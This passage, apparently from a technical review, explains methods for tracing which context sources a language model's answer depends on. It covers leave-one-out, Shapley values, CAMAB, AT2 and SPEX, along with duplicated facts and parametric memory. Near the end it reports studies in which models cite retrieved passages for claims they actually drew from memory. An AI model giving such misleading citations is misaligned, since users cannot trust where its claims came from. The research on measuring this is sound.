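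Even the exact Shapley values missed about a fifth to a quarter of the documents, so more model calls can't fix those errors. A Shapley value averages a document's effect over all combinations of documents, while the test measures the effect of removing one particular set from the full context. Nematov and colleagues attribute the errors to dependencies between documents.

With only ten documents, a tracer can search for the best set directly, as the researchers did. Ten documents form 45 pairs, so removing each pair in turn takes fewer calls than KernelSHAP's 64 and finds the best pair by definition. Direct search takes 252 calls for sets of five documents and 4,753 for pairs in a context of 98 sentences, so scores become more useful as direct search becomes impractical. The experiments don't show how many calls are needed to score 98 sentences, because 100 calls cover about a tenth of all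 the combinations of ten documents but a negligible fraction of those for 98 sentences.

### Faster leave-one-out

*AttriBoT* speeds up leave-one-out partly by caching. A language model's intermediate results for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so when the program removes the tenth sentence, it can reuse the saved results for the first nine. This halves the computation in theory, and in practice it made leave-one-out 1.6 times as fast with almost no change in the scores. Caching would help ContextCite much less, because a random ablation keeps, on average, only one sentence before the first one it removes.

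Like MExGen, which scores large units first, the program can also save model calls by scoring paragraphs before sentences. With ten paragraphs, it might remove each in turn, keep the two that matter most, and score their sentences in a context that contains only those two. If every paragraph has five sentences, this takes 20 removals instead of 50, and half of them are on a text a fifth as long. The shortcut assumes the effect of removing a paragraph is about equal to the sum of the effects of removing its sentences one at a time. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on HotpotQA, these two measures had a correlation of 0.97.

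The largest saving comes from a proxy, a smaller model that computes the probabilities of the target model's response. With the same Llama model as the target, scores from an 8-billion-parameter proxy had a correlation of 0.94 with the target's own scores, and a 1-billion-parameter proxy's had 0.88. The smaller proxy needs about one seventieth of the target's computation. Proxies from other model families also worked, but somewhat less well. A more careful version uses the proxy only to shortlist sources, which the target then scores. The 8-billion-parameter proxy's top ten sources included 85% of those the target scored exceptionally high.

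Together, these shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast as before, and 30 times as fast as generating the response. Accuracy fell by 10% when measured against sentences that people had marked as evidence, using mean average precision, which is high if the right sentences rank near the top. This probably understates the loss for contributive attribution, because the faster scores agreed better with the human markings than with the large model's own leave-one-out scores.

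Proxies are riskiest when the large model has a fact stored in its parameters that the small model lacks. The small model may then depend on a sentence for that fact and give the sentence a high score, even though the large model could have supplied the fact without it.

### Faster Shapley values from new answers

*TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) estimated Shapley values by rerunning the model on each shortened context. Its speed test used ten documents, with single tokens as sources and 100 random orders. At one token per step, 100 orders of a 1,500-token context would require about 150,000 versions of the context. A single question took 20.3 hours on one GPU with T5-XXL and 12.3 hours with the smaller T5-large.

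The method first scores documents, then sentences in the important documents, and finally words in the important sentences. Different ablations often produce the same few answers. For example, when the question is who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, the candidate answers are "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and two versions of Marie Curie's name. The program therefore stores every answer so far and checks them all in a single pass. The model has to write an answer token by token only when none of the stored ones matches what it would have written. This technique, called speculative decoding, doesn't change the answers.

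| Model | Ordinary method | Important parts only | With stored answers as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XXL | 20.3 hours | 1.96 hours | 1.10 hours |
| T5-large | 12.3 hours | 48.9 minutes | 10.0 minutes |

A third model, T5-FiD, processes each document separately before combining them to write an answer. The program can therefore process the documents once and change only which ones the model uses for each answer. This alone cut the time to compute document scores from 5.25 minutes to 2.75, while reusing stored answers cut it to 1.41. Processing the documents once also frees memory, so the model can write many answers in parallel. With 100 at a time, the scores took 8.51 seconds. This method doesn't work for models that read all the documents as one continuous text, because their results for each document depend on the documents before it.

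Enouen and colleagues tested the faster scores by using them to re-rank retrieved documents and measuring how many relevant ones came near the top. On Natural Questions, the area under the recall curve was 84.23 before re-ranking, 87.50 after re-ranking with ten random orders and 88.53 with 100. Ten orders therefore gave about three quarters of the improvement that 100 gave. They did not measure how close the faster scores were to exact Shapley values.

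On MIRACL, another retrieval dataset, re-ranking by Shapley values lowered the area from 80.18 to 77.33 even with 100 orders. Enouen and colleagues attribute the drop to the dataset's sparse relevance labels, and re-ranking did help with extra labels based on a model's answers. A document can be relevant to a question without having influenced the answer, so these results are only indirect evidence about the accuracy of the scores.

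### Choosing each ablation from earlier results

KernelSHAP and ContextCite choose their ablations without regard to earlier results. Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, treat the choice as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who must decide which slot machines to keep playing. Their method, CAMAB, assumes that v is a weighted sum over the sentences present, plus noise. It keeps an estimate of each sentence's weight and of how uncertain that estimate is. Each round has three steps:

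1. Draw a plausible value for every weight, with more variation for the uncertain ones.
2. Run the model on the sentences whose drawn values are positive.
3. Use the measured log-probability to update the estimates.

A sentence that seems helpful stays in most later contexts, while an uncertain one is included in some and left out of others until its estimate stabilizes. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 HotpotQA questions. Each number is the drop in average log-probability per token after removing the three sentences a method ranks highest, so higher is better.

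| Method | 20 calls | 40 calls | 60 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMAB | 0.617 | 0.676 | 0.691 | 0.693 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.362 | 0.614 | 0.666 | 0.704 |

CAMAB did better with 40 calls than KernelSHAP did with 60, and Pan and colleagues report that it needs up to 30% fewer calls. Its advantage was greatest at 20 calls, but by 100 calls KernelSHAP had overtaken it on this measure and for the top five sentences, though not for the top sentence alone. On news summaries with 40 calls, the two were nearly equal for the top three sentences, at 0.840 and 0.843.

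CAMAB probably stops improving because it spends most of its calls on combinations that already look promising and learns little about the others. Pan and colleagues warn that it can settle on an inferior ranking, and suggest that methods with broader sampling may do better when calls are plentiful. CAMAB may need fewer calls than ContextCite but keep the user waiting longer, because it must wait for each result before choosing the next ablation, while ContextCite can run all its ablations at once.

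### Learning from ablations in advance

AT2 (Attribution with Attention) is the faster method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues found about as accurate as ContextCite's regression. It makes all its ablations during training, so tracing a new response takes none. A language model contains many attention heads, components that each assign their own weights to the earlier tokens. Some heads focus on text that matters for the statement, while others focus on seemingly unrelated text. AT2 scores source j as

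Σ θₕ × aₕⱼ

where aₕⱼ is the attention that head h gives to the source while the model writes the statement, averaged over the statement's tokens. The coefficient θₕ expresses how much that head's attention should count. Training adjusts these coefficients until the scores predict the effects of random ablations as well as possible.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained AT2 on 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, or about 64,000 model calls. Scoring a new response then took less than half the time of one call. Running 32 ablations for every response would use as many calls as the training did after about 2,000 responses, and running 256 would do so after about 250. Training on general instructions worked about as well as training on the same kind of task, so a user may not need examples from their own application.

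Like other attention methods, AT2 requires access to the model's internals. It also needs new training for each model and ignores interactions between sources. Attention reflects all the words the model might have generated, not only those it did. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both, and a source that favoured "dog" may get a high score for a statement about a cat. AT2's scores only predict what an ablation would do, but a user can check the highest score with one extra call, by removing that source and measuring the original response again.

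## What happens when sources repeat or depend on one another?

Suppose the context raises v from −5 to −1, a gain of 4, and only two of its sources, A and B, matter. A and B may state the same fact, like the two sentences that dated the bridge, so that either one is enough for the whole gain. Or the model may need both, for example because A gives the year construction began and B says how long it took. Researchers call the first case redundancy and the second synergy.

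| | Either is enough | The model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| v with neither | −5 | −5 |
| v with only A, or only B | −1 | −5 |
| v with both | −1 | −1 |
| Leave-one-out scores | 0 and 0 | 4 and 4 |
| Shapley values | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Pairwise interaction | −4 | +4 |

The Shapley and Banzhaf values are each the same in both columns. Leave-one-out separates the two cases, but its zeros for A and B are indistinguishable from those of irrelevant sources.

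The last row of the table is

v(A and B) − v(only A) − v(only B) + v(neither)

which compares the gain from both sources together with the sum of their separate gains. It is negative for redundancy, positive for synergy, and zero if the two gains simply add up. The result depends on the scale of v. If each of two sources doubles the probability of a response, from 0.1 to 0.2 and then to 0.4, their interaction is 0 in log-probability but +0.1 in plain probability.

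With more than two copies, the individual scores shrink at a rate that depends on the method. The next table again assumes that the total gain is 4 and that any one copy can produce all of it.

| Copies | Shapley value of each | Score of each in an equally weighted fit | Sum of the equally weighted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.008 | 0.08 |

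An equally weighted fit credits a copy only for combinations that lack all the other copies, and these become rarer as the number of copies grows. If a fact appears ten times, a random half of the context will omit all ten copies about once in 1,024 ablations. ContextCite with 32 ablations would have a 97% chance of never testing the model without the fact, and it would probably give every copy a score of zero. KernelSHAP always includes the empty context, so its scores still add up to 4.

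The pairwise test can also miss redundancy when there are extra copies. With three copies, the interaction between A and B is −4 if the third copy is absent but 0 if it is present, because removing both A and B then changes nothing.

### Do copies add anything?

These examples assume that a second copy adds nothing to v. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this assumption with questions about invented events, which models could not answer from parametric memory. They gave models with 1 to 12 billion parameters up to five documents, each of which was enough by itself for GPT-4o to find the answer. Neither exact copies of one document nor paraphrases by another model significantly improved accuracy, but documents from different genres, such as a news story and a blog post about the same event,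 improved it by 17% to 47%.

Two documents that both contain the answer are not necessarily redundant if the model sometimes fails to find it in one of them. Accuracy is also a coarser measure than log-probability, and another copy might make a correct answer more likely without changing whether the model gives it. Ross and colleagues cite an earlier study, CUE-R, in which duplicating a passage left accuracy unchanged but shifted the model's attribution of its answer.

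### Duplicates, halves and two-step questions

Nematov and colleagues examined such cases in a third experiment, also with invented facts. They used chatbots to write 20 questions for each of three situations and checked the results by hand. In the first situation, two documents repeated the same fact. In the second, each document supplied half of the answer. In the third, the model had to use one document to make sense of the other. Eight irrelevant documents followed the two important ones. They asked every question twice, swapping the order of the two important documents the second time.

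When the two documents were near-duplicates, whichever came first got the higher score. Nematov and colleagues call this position bias. Their example suggests that the bias may lie in the model's choice of words, and that the scores measure it correctly. The question was about the traditional greeting in Blimpton. One document described "touching elbows" and the other an "elbow-touch greeting", and the model's answer used the phrase from whichever document came first. Since v is the log-probability of that exact answer, the first document did contribute more to it.

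When two documents each supplied half of the answer, every method ranked both above the rest. But the scores looked much like those for duplicates, with one document high and the other slightly lower, so a reader couldn't use them to tell the two cases apart. The published example is weak because the model, when asked for the two functions of a magical loom, replies only that the loom "performs two functions", which leaves no specific function to trace.

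The two-step questions gave the most lopsided scores. In one of them, document A names Lyra Vael as the most popular actor on a planet, document B gives her salary, and the question asks for the salary of the most popular actor. All the methods gave B most of the credit, even when the researchers swapped the documents. Average scores across all the two-step questions showed the same pattern on all three models.

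Nematov and colleagues conclude that the methods underestimate A, which the reasoning requires. However, the model may not have reasoned that way. Document B describes Lyra Vael as one of the highest earners, so a model that saw only B could guess that the question was about her. Suppose v is −5 with neither document, −4.5 with only A, −2 with only B and −1 with both. The Shapley values are then 0.75 for A and 3.25 for B, which correctly describe a model that barely needs A. Teacher forcing would increase the imbalance, because the answer names the actor before it gives her salary, and her name stays in place while the program scores the salary. A stricter test would include the salaries of several actors, so that B alone would not be enough.

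### Three questions about a repeated fact

In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how often facts repeat in real documents, which invented examples can't show. They used two sets of questions about long documents with charts and tables. In one example, the question asks what share of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The benchmark marks a chart on page 7 as the source of the answer, 92%, but the same percentage appears in the text on that page and in a chart and a sentence on page 34.

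Yuan and colleagues separate three questions that a tracer might want to ask about such a fact:

- Is this region necessary? Masking the region and checking whether the answer changes will settle this.
- Does the answer depend on the fact? To find out, the tracer has to mask every place that states it.
- Which copy did the model read? Neither kind of masking can show this.

Leave-one-out is therefore right to give each of two copies a score of 0, if the score means only that the model could have answered without that copy. These scores do not show that the answer came from somewhere other than the document. The third question is the hardest, because masking A, B or both can give exactly the same results whichever copy the model used. Differences in wording, as in the Blimpton answers, may hint at which one it was.

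In the first benchmark, MMLongBench-Doc, 19.5% of questions had at least one exact restatement of a required fact outside the marked location. In the second, MMDocRAG, the model receives 15 retrieved passages and images, and for 28% of questions at least one unmarked item supplied a required fact by itself. Repetition was most common in financial reports, at 54% of questions, and least common in tutorial slides, at 4%. The language model Claude annotated the questions, and two people independently checked 60 of them. They found copies that Claude had missed. Correcting for this raises the estimates to roughly a third of questions in both benchmarks, although the correction uses only 15 questions from each.

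Retrieval makes the problem worse because a search for relevant text tends to return several versions of the same fact. For half of the MMLongBench-Doc questions with a copy on another page, a keyword search returned both the marked page and a copy in its top five pages. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* leaves out one step of KernelSHAP because that step assumes independent inputs, and retrieved documents often overlap.

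### What masking one location misses

Yuan and colleagues then tested how often a single mask is misleading. They gave models six pages at a time and covered the relevant lines with grey boxes or, for the text-only model, replaced them with a marker. The table covers questions that each model answered correctly with nothing masked. The third column of figures shows the share of answers that stayed correct after the first mask but became wrong once the researchers masked every copy they had found. The last column shows control questions, for which they had found no copy.

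| Model | Still correct, marked location masked | Still correct, every copy masked | Survived the first mask only | Controls still correct, marked location masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 31.0% | 55.2% | 15.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9% | 30.8% | 46.2% | 20.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8% | 53.1% | 40.6% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% | 11.4% |

For 41% to 56% of the answers, the marked location would therefore seem not to matter under the usual test, even though the answer depended on the fact stated there. Random masks of the same total area changed only 4% to 10% of answers, so the amount of missing text does not explain the result. Each percentage for repeated facts comes from only 25 to 32 answers, so the margins of error are wide. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the 95% interval around 40.6% runs from 22.6% to 59.4%.

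Two models, InternVL3 and GPT-6.1 Sol, failed a check that Yuan and colleagues had set in advance, because too many of their control answers survived masking. Most survived because the fact was still in the input, often in a picture that the search for copies had missed. Missed copies make the figures in the third column too low, because those figures exclude answers that survive both masks.

The researchers also ran ContextCite on the text-only model, with blocks of text as sources and 128 ablations. The best-ranked marked block had an average rank of 2.7 for control questions and 13.0 for repeated facts. Its score was about a third as high when the fact had copies, but the scores of all the copies added up to about one block's score in the controls, as expected for facts stated two or three times. A reader who looked only at the top five blocks could easily miss every copy. The average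 of 13.0 covers 24 questions and has a 95% interval from 3.0 to 29.4, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

Repetition also affects tests of attribution methods. If people have marked only one location, a method that finds a copy gets no credit. Yuan and colleagues rescored four page-search systems on questions with a copy on another page, this time counting copies as correct, and the share of questions with a correct top result rose by 13 to 24 percentage points. Another benchmark, DocAttriBench, builds its answer key by masking one element at a time and discards ambiguous cases. Of the questions that Yuan and colleagues had annotated, it kept 68% of those without copies but only 37% of those with copies. A method can therefore do well on DocAttriBench without being tested on many repeated facts.

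### Masking all the copies together

The obvious remedy is to treat all the copies as one source. To do this, the tracer first has to find them. Yuan and colleagues automated the search with Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

1. The model reads the marked region and writes down the fact in one sentence, with its key numbers, names or phrases.
2. A keyword search collects other blocks of text that might state the same fact.
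3. The model looks at each of these blocks and decides whether it establishes the fact by itself, with the same value.
4. The program masks the original region and every block that passes.

Masking the whole blocks that the automatic search found lowered the share of surviving answers from 76–86% to 32–38% on the three smaller models. Masking every annotated copy, also in whole blocks, lowered it to 20–24%, so the automatic search achieved 78% of the possible reduction. Masking an equal area of unrelated text changed the share by less than five percentage points in either direction.

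The search found only 55% of the pages with copies, and 32% of the pages it selected contained none. Its overall effect was better than one would expect from these figures because the tracer needs to find only the copies in the model's input, not every copy in a long document.

A cruder rule masks every block that contains one of the key numbers or phrases. It removed the answer even more often, leaving 8% to 21% correct, but it masked three times as much text. Only 27% of the extra blocks were real copies, compared with 61% for the checked search, because a figure such as "41%" can appear in many unrelated places. The rule also changed whether the model was right on 9.5% of control questions, compared with 3.3% for the checked search. Losing an answer after such broad masking therefore doesn't prove that the model needed the fact.

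*RISE*, the method in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), credits each source only with what the rest of the context cannot supply, so duplicates don't receive credit for repeating one another. This is useful for finding the smallest set of sources that a model needs. But two exact copies should both score close to zero under this definition, which doesn't help someone find where a fact came from.

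### Finding interactions with SPEX

Searching for copies doesn't reveal synergy, because two sentences that the model has to combine may have no words in common. Measuring every interaction directly quickly becomes impractical, since a context of 98 sentences has 152,096 sets of three. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids testing them one by one by assuming that only a few interactions are large.

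SPEX writes v as a sum with one term for every possible set of sources T:

v(S) = Σ F(T) × (−1)^(number of sources that S and T share)

This is a Fourier transform for functions of ones and zeros. The coefficient F(T) expresses how much the sources in T matter as a group, and the formula adds it when the context contains an even number of them and subtracts it when the number is odd. For the two cases at the start of this section, the coefficients are:

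| Set T | Either is enough | The model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Empty set | −2 | −4 |
| A | −1 | −1 |
| B | −1 | −1 |
| A and B | −1 | +1 |

The coefficient of the empty set is the average of v. A source's Banzhaf value is −2 times its own coefficient, which gives 2 in both cases. The pairwise interaction is 4 times the coefficient of the pair, which gives −4 in the first case and +4 in the second. With more than two sources, this formula gives the interaction averaged over all combinations of the other sources. A linear formula can use only the single-source terms, whose coefficients account for two thirds of the variance of v in both cases.

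A hundred sources have about 10³⁰ coefficients. If nearly all of them are close to zero, carefully chosen ablations can locate the large ones:

1. SPEX picks eight random groups of sources and runs the model on the 256 contexts it gets by switching whole groups on or off. The results do not give individual coefficients, but they give 256 sums of coefficients. As few coefficients are large, many of these sums contain only one.
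2. It repeats the 256 runs with certain sources flipped, so that those that were present are now absent and the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if the flipped sources include an odd number of members of its set. Flipping A, for example, reverses the sign for the pair A and B, whereas flipping both leaves it unchanged.
3. Each change of sign is a clue to which sources are in the set. SPEX chooses the flips with an error-correcting code, a technique from digital communication, so that it can still identify the set if some clues are wrong.
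4. It subtracts each coefficient it has found from the sums that include it. This can leave another large coefficient on its own, and the search continues until it finds no more.

SPEX does all this with three separate choices of random groups. The number of model calls grows only with the logarithm of the number of sources, but it starts high. With eight groups, SPEX uses 31,488 calls for 93 to 215 sources and 43,008 for about 1,000 to 2,000. With four groups, it needs 1,968 and 2,688 calls for the same ranges.

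### What the interactions add

Kang and colleagues measured how well each method's formula predicted v for 10,000 random combinations of sources. They report R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B on HotpotQA, where the sources are sentences, and on DROP, where the questions require counting or arithmetic and the sources are words. "Pairs added" means an equally weighted fit that also has a term for each pair of sources, which was too slow to run on the longer inputs.

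| Input | SPEX | LIME | Banzhaf | SHAP | Pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.38 | −1.09 | 0.63 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.31 | – |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.48 | −0.23 | – |

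Interactions between sources clearly matter here, since single-source scores explain only about half of the variance or less. The unexplained share may be smaller on other datasets, because HotpotQA questions require the model to combine facts. SHAP's negative figures are weaker evidence against it than they seem, because Shapley values are designed to divide up the total change, while the test uses random combinations, most of which keep about half of the sources.

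The table also shows that SPEX is not always necessary. For contexts of 16 to 63 sentences, an ordinary regression that included every pair of sentences worked about as well. A context of 14 sentences has 16,384 combinations, fewer than the 21,504 calls that SPEX allows for an input of that size, so a tracer could try them all.

In longer inputs, SPEX can find groups of sources that the alternatives can't. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, people had marked three as necessary for the answer, and SPEX identified those three as the strongest three-way interaction. It also handles cases where single-source scores are misleading. In the review "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words separately gave positive scores to both "never" and "fails", but SPEX attributed the positive sentiment to the two words together.

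### Fewer calls with ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of calls for one response is too many for most uses. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by using a second regularity. When a set of sources has a large coefficient, the smaller sets inside it usually do too. In tests on film reviews and image captions, removing one member from a set with a large coefficient left another such set more than 80% of the time.

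Decision trees are good at finding this kind of pattern. A tree might split first on whether A is present and then, if it is, on whether B is. Fitting the tree can reveal that A and B interact once it has shown that A matters. ProxySPEX runs the language model on random combinations of sources and fits gradient-boosted trees to the results. These are a series of trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. ProxySPEX then calculates the Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees, without calling the language model again, and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough in the two tasks where Butler and colleagues checked this.

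ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many calls as SPEX to predict v equally well. Its predictions were 15% to 25% better on average than those of the lasso, the regression that ContextCite uses. ProxySPEX kept improving with more calls, whereas the lasso soon stopped. For 100 sources, these tests used about 1,300 to 5,300 calls. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) describes a much faster way to extract interactions from the trees, though this speeds up only the calculation that follows the model calls.

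Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that trees do worse when a group matters but its members don't matter separately. Contradictory sources can behave like this. If A and B each raise v by 4 alone but cancel out when both are present, their separate coefficients are 0 and the coefficient of the pair is −2. Splitting on A alone brings no benefit, so the tree may never test B. SPEX avoids this problem because it does not build up from single sources, but it can fail if there are many moderately large interactions instead of a few dominant ones.

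Even 1,300 calls is a lot compared with ContextCite's 32. Somebody with a shortlist of ten sources can measure all 45 pairwise interactions with just 56 calls, one for the full context and one for each source or pair removed from it. A strongly negative interaction suggests copies, which the tracer can then remove together. However, this test misses a fact with a third copy, and a shortlist based on ContextCite's scores may leave out the copies because splitting the credit lowers their ranks. Searching the context for the key number or name in the answer before choosing which sources to remove can help find these copies.

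## Can the scores separate what came from the context from what the model already knew?

If several sentences in the context repeat a fact, a tracer can remove them all together. If the fact is also in the model's parametric memory, one copy stays in place whatever the tracer removes. Suppose one sentence in the context gives the bridge's opening year, another describes the tram line, and the model answers, "The bridge opened in 1937." With invented numbers, removing a sentence might have these effects:

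| Sentence removed | Does the model already know the year? | v before | v after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening year | No | −1 | −8 | 7 |
| Opening year | Yes | −1 | −1.2 | 0.2 |
| Tram line | Yes or no | −1 | −1.1 | 0.1 |

A score near zero may therefore mean that the sentence is irrelevant or that the model already knew the information in it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn that ContextCite can give a low score to a sentence that supports the statement when the model already knew that information.

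Shapley values don't help here. They credit a copy within the context because some combinations of sources leave out the other copies, but no combination leaves out the model's memory. In the second row, v is already close to −1.2 for an empty context, so there is almost nothing to divide among the sources. That value shows that the model could have written the statement unaided, but not whether it relied on its memory when the sentence was in the context.

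### Fine-tuning models on half of the evidence

Researchers usually can't check what a model learned in training, because most developers don't publish their training data. Trinh and colleagues therefore fine-tuned models (trained them further) on a known set of documents and compared attribution scores from before and after.

The WMDP-Cyber++ dataset has 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Each question comes with six passages, three from the documents used for fine-tuning and three from documents kept out of it. A search finds ten candidates in each set, GPT-4o rates them, and the three rated highest are used. GPT-4o then joins the six passages, in random order, into one continuous text in which each part can still be traced to its passage. The three models were LLaMA3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. When the models had no context and had to rely on what they knew, fine-tuning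 raised accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% for LLaMA3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B.

Three of the four methods were ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM. The fourth, TokenShapley, compares the model's internal representations of the response tokens with those of the context tokens, and uses a version of the Shapley value to divide the credit among the closest matches. Trinh and colleagues used four new metrics:

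- The base-model context attribution score (BCS) combines two shares of the accuracy that the context adds: the share that the top-ranked passages provide alone, and the share that disappears without them. It is the square root of their product.
- Cross-model context attribution consistency (CAC) measures how similar a method's rankings are before and after fine-tuning, counting the top ranks for most. It is 1 if the rankings are identical.
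- The attribution preservation score (APS) is the harmonic mean of the first two.
- Source separation precision (SSP) is the share of passages whose origin a method labels correctly. Guessing would get 0.5.

The table shows CAC for each model, and BCS for the single top-ranked passage.

| Method | CAC, LLaMA3-8B | CAC, Qwen3-8B | CAC, Qwen3-32B | BCS, LLaMA3-8B | BCS, Qwen3-8B | BCS, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
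| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.46 |

Two random rankings of six passages would have a CAC of about 0.33 on average, so several of these rankings agree little more than random ones would. TracLLM had the highest BCS on every model, but its rankings were among the least stable. After fine-tuning, the scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM fell, while TokenShapley's hardly changed. The first three methods' scores all depend on the probability of the response, so they would be expected to fall if the models now needed the context less.

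Fine-tuning changes a model in many ways, so some of the reshuffling may have nothing to do with the facts in the passages. Running the same comparison on a model fine-tuned on unrelated text would show how much of the reshuffling happens without those facts.

To measure SSP, Trinh and colleagues had to turn scores into labels, because none of the methods reports where knowledge came from. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, they labelled a passage "context" if it had at least an average share of the total positive score, and "memory" otherwise. For ContextCite and TracLLM, they compared each passage's score with how well the model could reproduce the response without any context. The best SSP was 0.52, for TokenShapley on LLaMA3-8B, and moving the cut-off didn't help.

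This is good evidence that the scores don't show which passages a model saw in training, but weaker evidence that they misjudge which passages it used. SSP includes only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without context and the original model couldn't, so the fine-tuned model may not have needed any of the six passages. A passage kept out of fine-tuning may also state the same fact as one that was included, because GPT-4o picked both for their relevance to the same question. In one definition, the paper also describes the questions and answers as drawn from the training set. If they were, the model could have learned an answer without learning the passage behind it.

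### Should a known fact still get a high score?

Trinh and colleagues regard the low CAC as a failure. They distinguish the effect of a passage's text on the response from the contribution of the knowledge it carries, and argue that a passage that helps to answer a question should keep its rank even if the model has learned the same thing elsewhere. Their example is a passage that correctly says a function called df.append() works in version 1 of pandas, a data analysis library. A model that already knows this would give the same answer without the passage, so the passage would get a low score. A system that discards low-scoring text would then lose the evidence a user needs to check the answer.

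The low score is correct under Cohen-Wang and colleagues' definition. ContextCite measures how much this model's response depends on the passage, and that dependence is weaker after fine-tuning. A method whose scores stayed the same would miss this change.

Both sides describe the same behaviour and disagree about what users need. Someone deciding which documents to keep as evidence needs to know which ones support the answer, and removing documents is a poor way to find out. Identifying that support is close to what Worledge and colleagues call corroborative attribution. If a user is instead investigating why a model wrote something, they need to know how the text influenced it, and a change in rank after fine-tuning is informative. Trinh and colleagues' criticism is strongest against systems that use the scores to find supporting evidence, such as SelfCite, which rewards a model for citing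 the sentences whose removal has the most effect.

### Changing a fact and asking again

Abbas, Zia and Windridge, in *Cited but Unused*, tested where answers came from by putting false values in the context. Their method, counterfactual value substitution, works like this:

1. Find a value, usually a year, that appears in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages.
2. Replace it everywhere in the passages, including their titles, with a false one.
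3. Ask the question again.
4. If the model gives the false value, classify the claim as coming from the context. If it repeats the original value, classify it as coming from memory. If it gives neither, discard the case.

They also leave out questions that already contain the value. In one case, the edited passages gave 1967 as the year of the first iPhone, and Qwen2.5-7B wrote that Apple released it on June 29, 1967. In another, the passages dated *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, but the model gave the correct year, 1977, and cited three of the passages.

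Abbas and colleagues asked 800 questions from ASQA, a set of factual questions, with five retrieved passages each.

| Model | Claims from memory | Of these, with a citation | Claims from the context with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% (6 of 498) | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% (27 of 417) | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% (38 of 456) | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% (35 of 426) | 100% | 96% |
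| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% (56 of 420) | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% (70 of 446) | 94% | 98% |

Larger Qwen models answered from memory more often, though the differences between the three largest are within the margin of error. Llama-3.1-8B did so about twice as often as the Qwen model of similar size. The two smallest models often ignored the citation format. The others cited passages about as often for claims from memory as for claims from the context, so a citation is almost no help in telling where a claim came from.

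van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, offer a possible explanation. They gave Llama-3.1-8B short questions with either a relevant or an irrelevant document, and swapped parts of its internal activity between the two runs to see which parts affected the decision to cite. Much depended on whether the subject of the question, such as Uganda, also appeared in the document. The model's internal state at the answer itself was not among the most decisive parts. When they amplified the components that favoured citing by 20%, more than 90% of missing citations appeared and the answers hardly changed. The model can evidently decide what to answer and whether to cite by partly separate routes, at least on questions this simple.

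Another test gives much higher figures. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), Wallat, Heuss and colleagues took short phrases from the answers of Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model, and added them to documents that didn't support them. When the model repeated the phrase in a new answer, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, and 57% of the time if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it. These figures aren't comparable with those from value substitution, because this test measures how easily a matching phrase attracts a citation, while value substitution measures how often the model ignores the passages.

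### What the labels can and cannot establish

The first version of the value substitution test changed the passages but not their titles, a mistake that roughly doubled most of the rates. If a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" now said 2029 in its text, the model could take 2016 from the title, and the test would classify its answer as coming from memory. Correcting this lowered the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Abbas and colleagues found the mistake because human checkers disagreed with the automatic labels in 18 of 97 sampled cases, 15 of them because of the unchanged titles. Any test that edits a model's context can have the same problem if even one copy of the original value remains.

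The rates also depend on how implausible the false value is. Qwen2.5-7B gave the original value for 4.6% of claims when years were moved by two to five, 8.2% with the default change of 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% with a change of 120 to 200 years. A model may process the passage fully and still not adopt an absurd date, so Abbas and colleagues describe the result as resistance to contradicting evidence.

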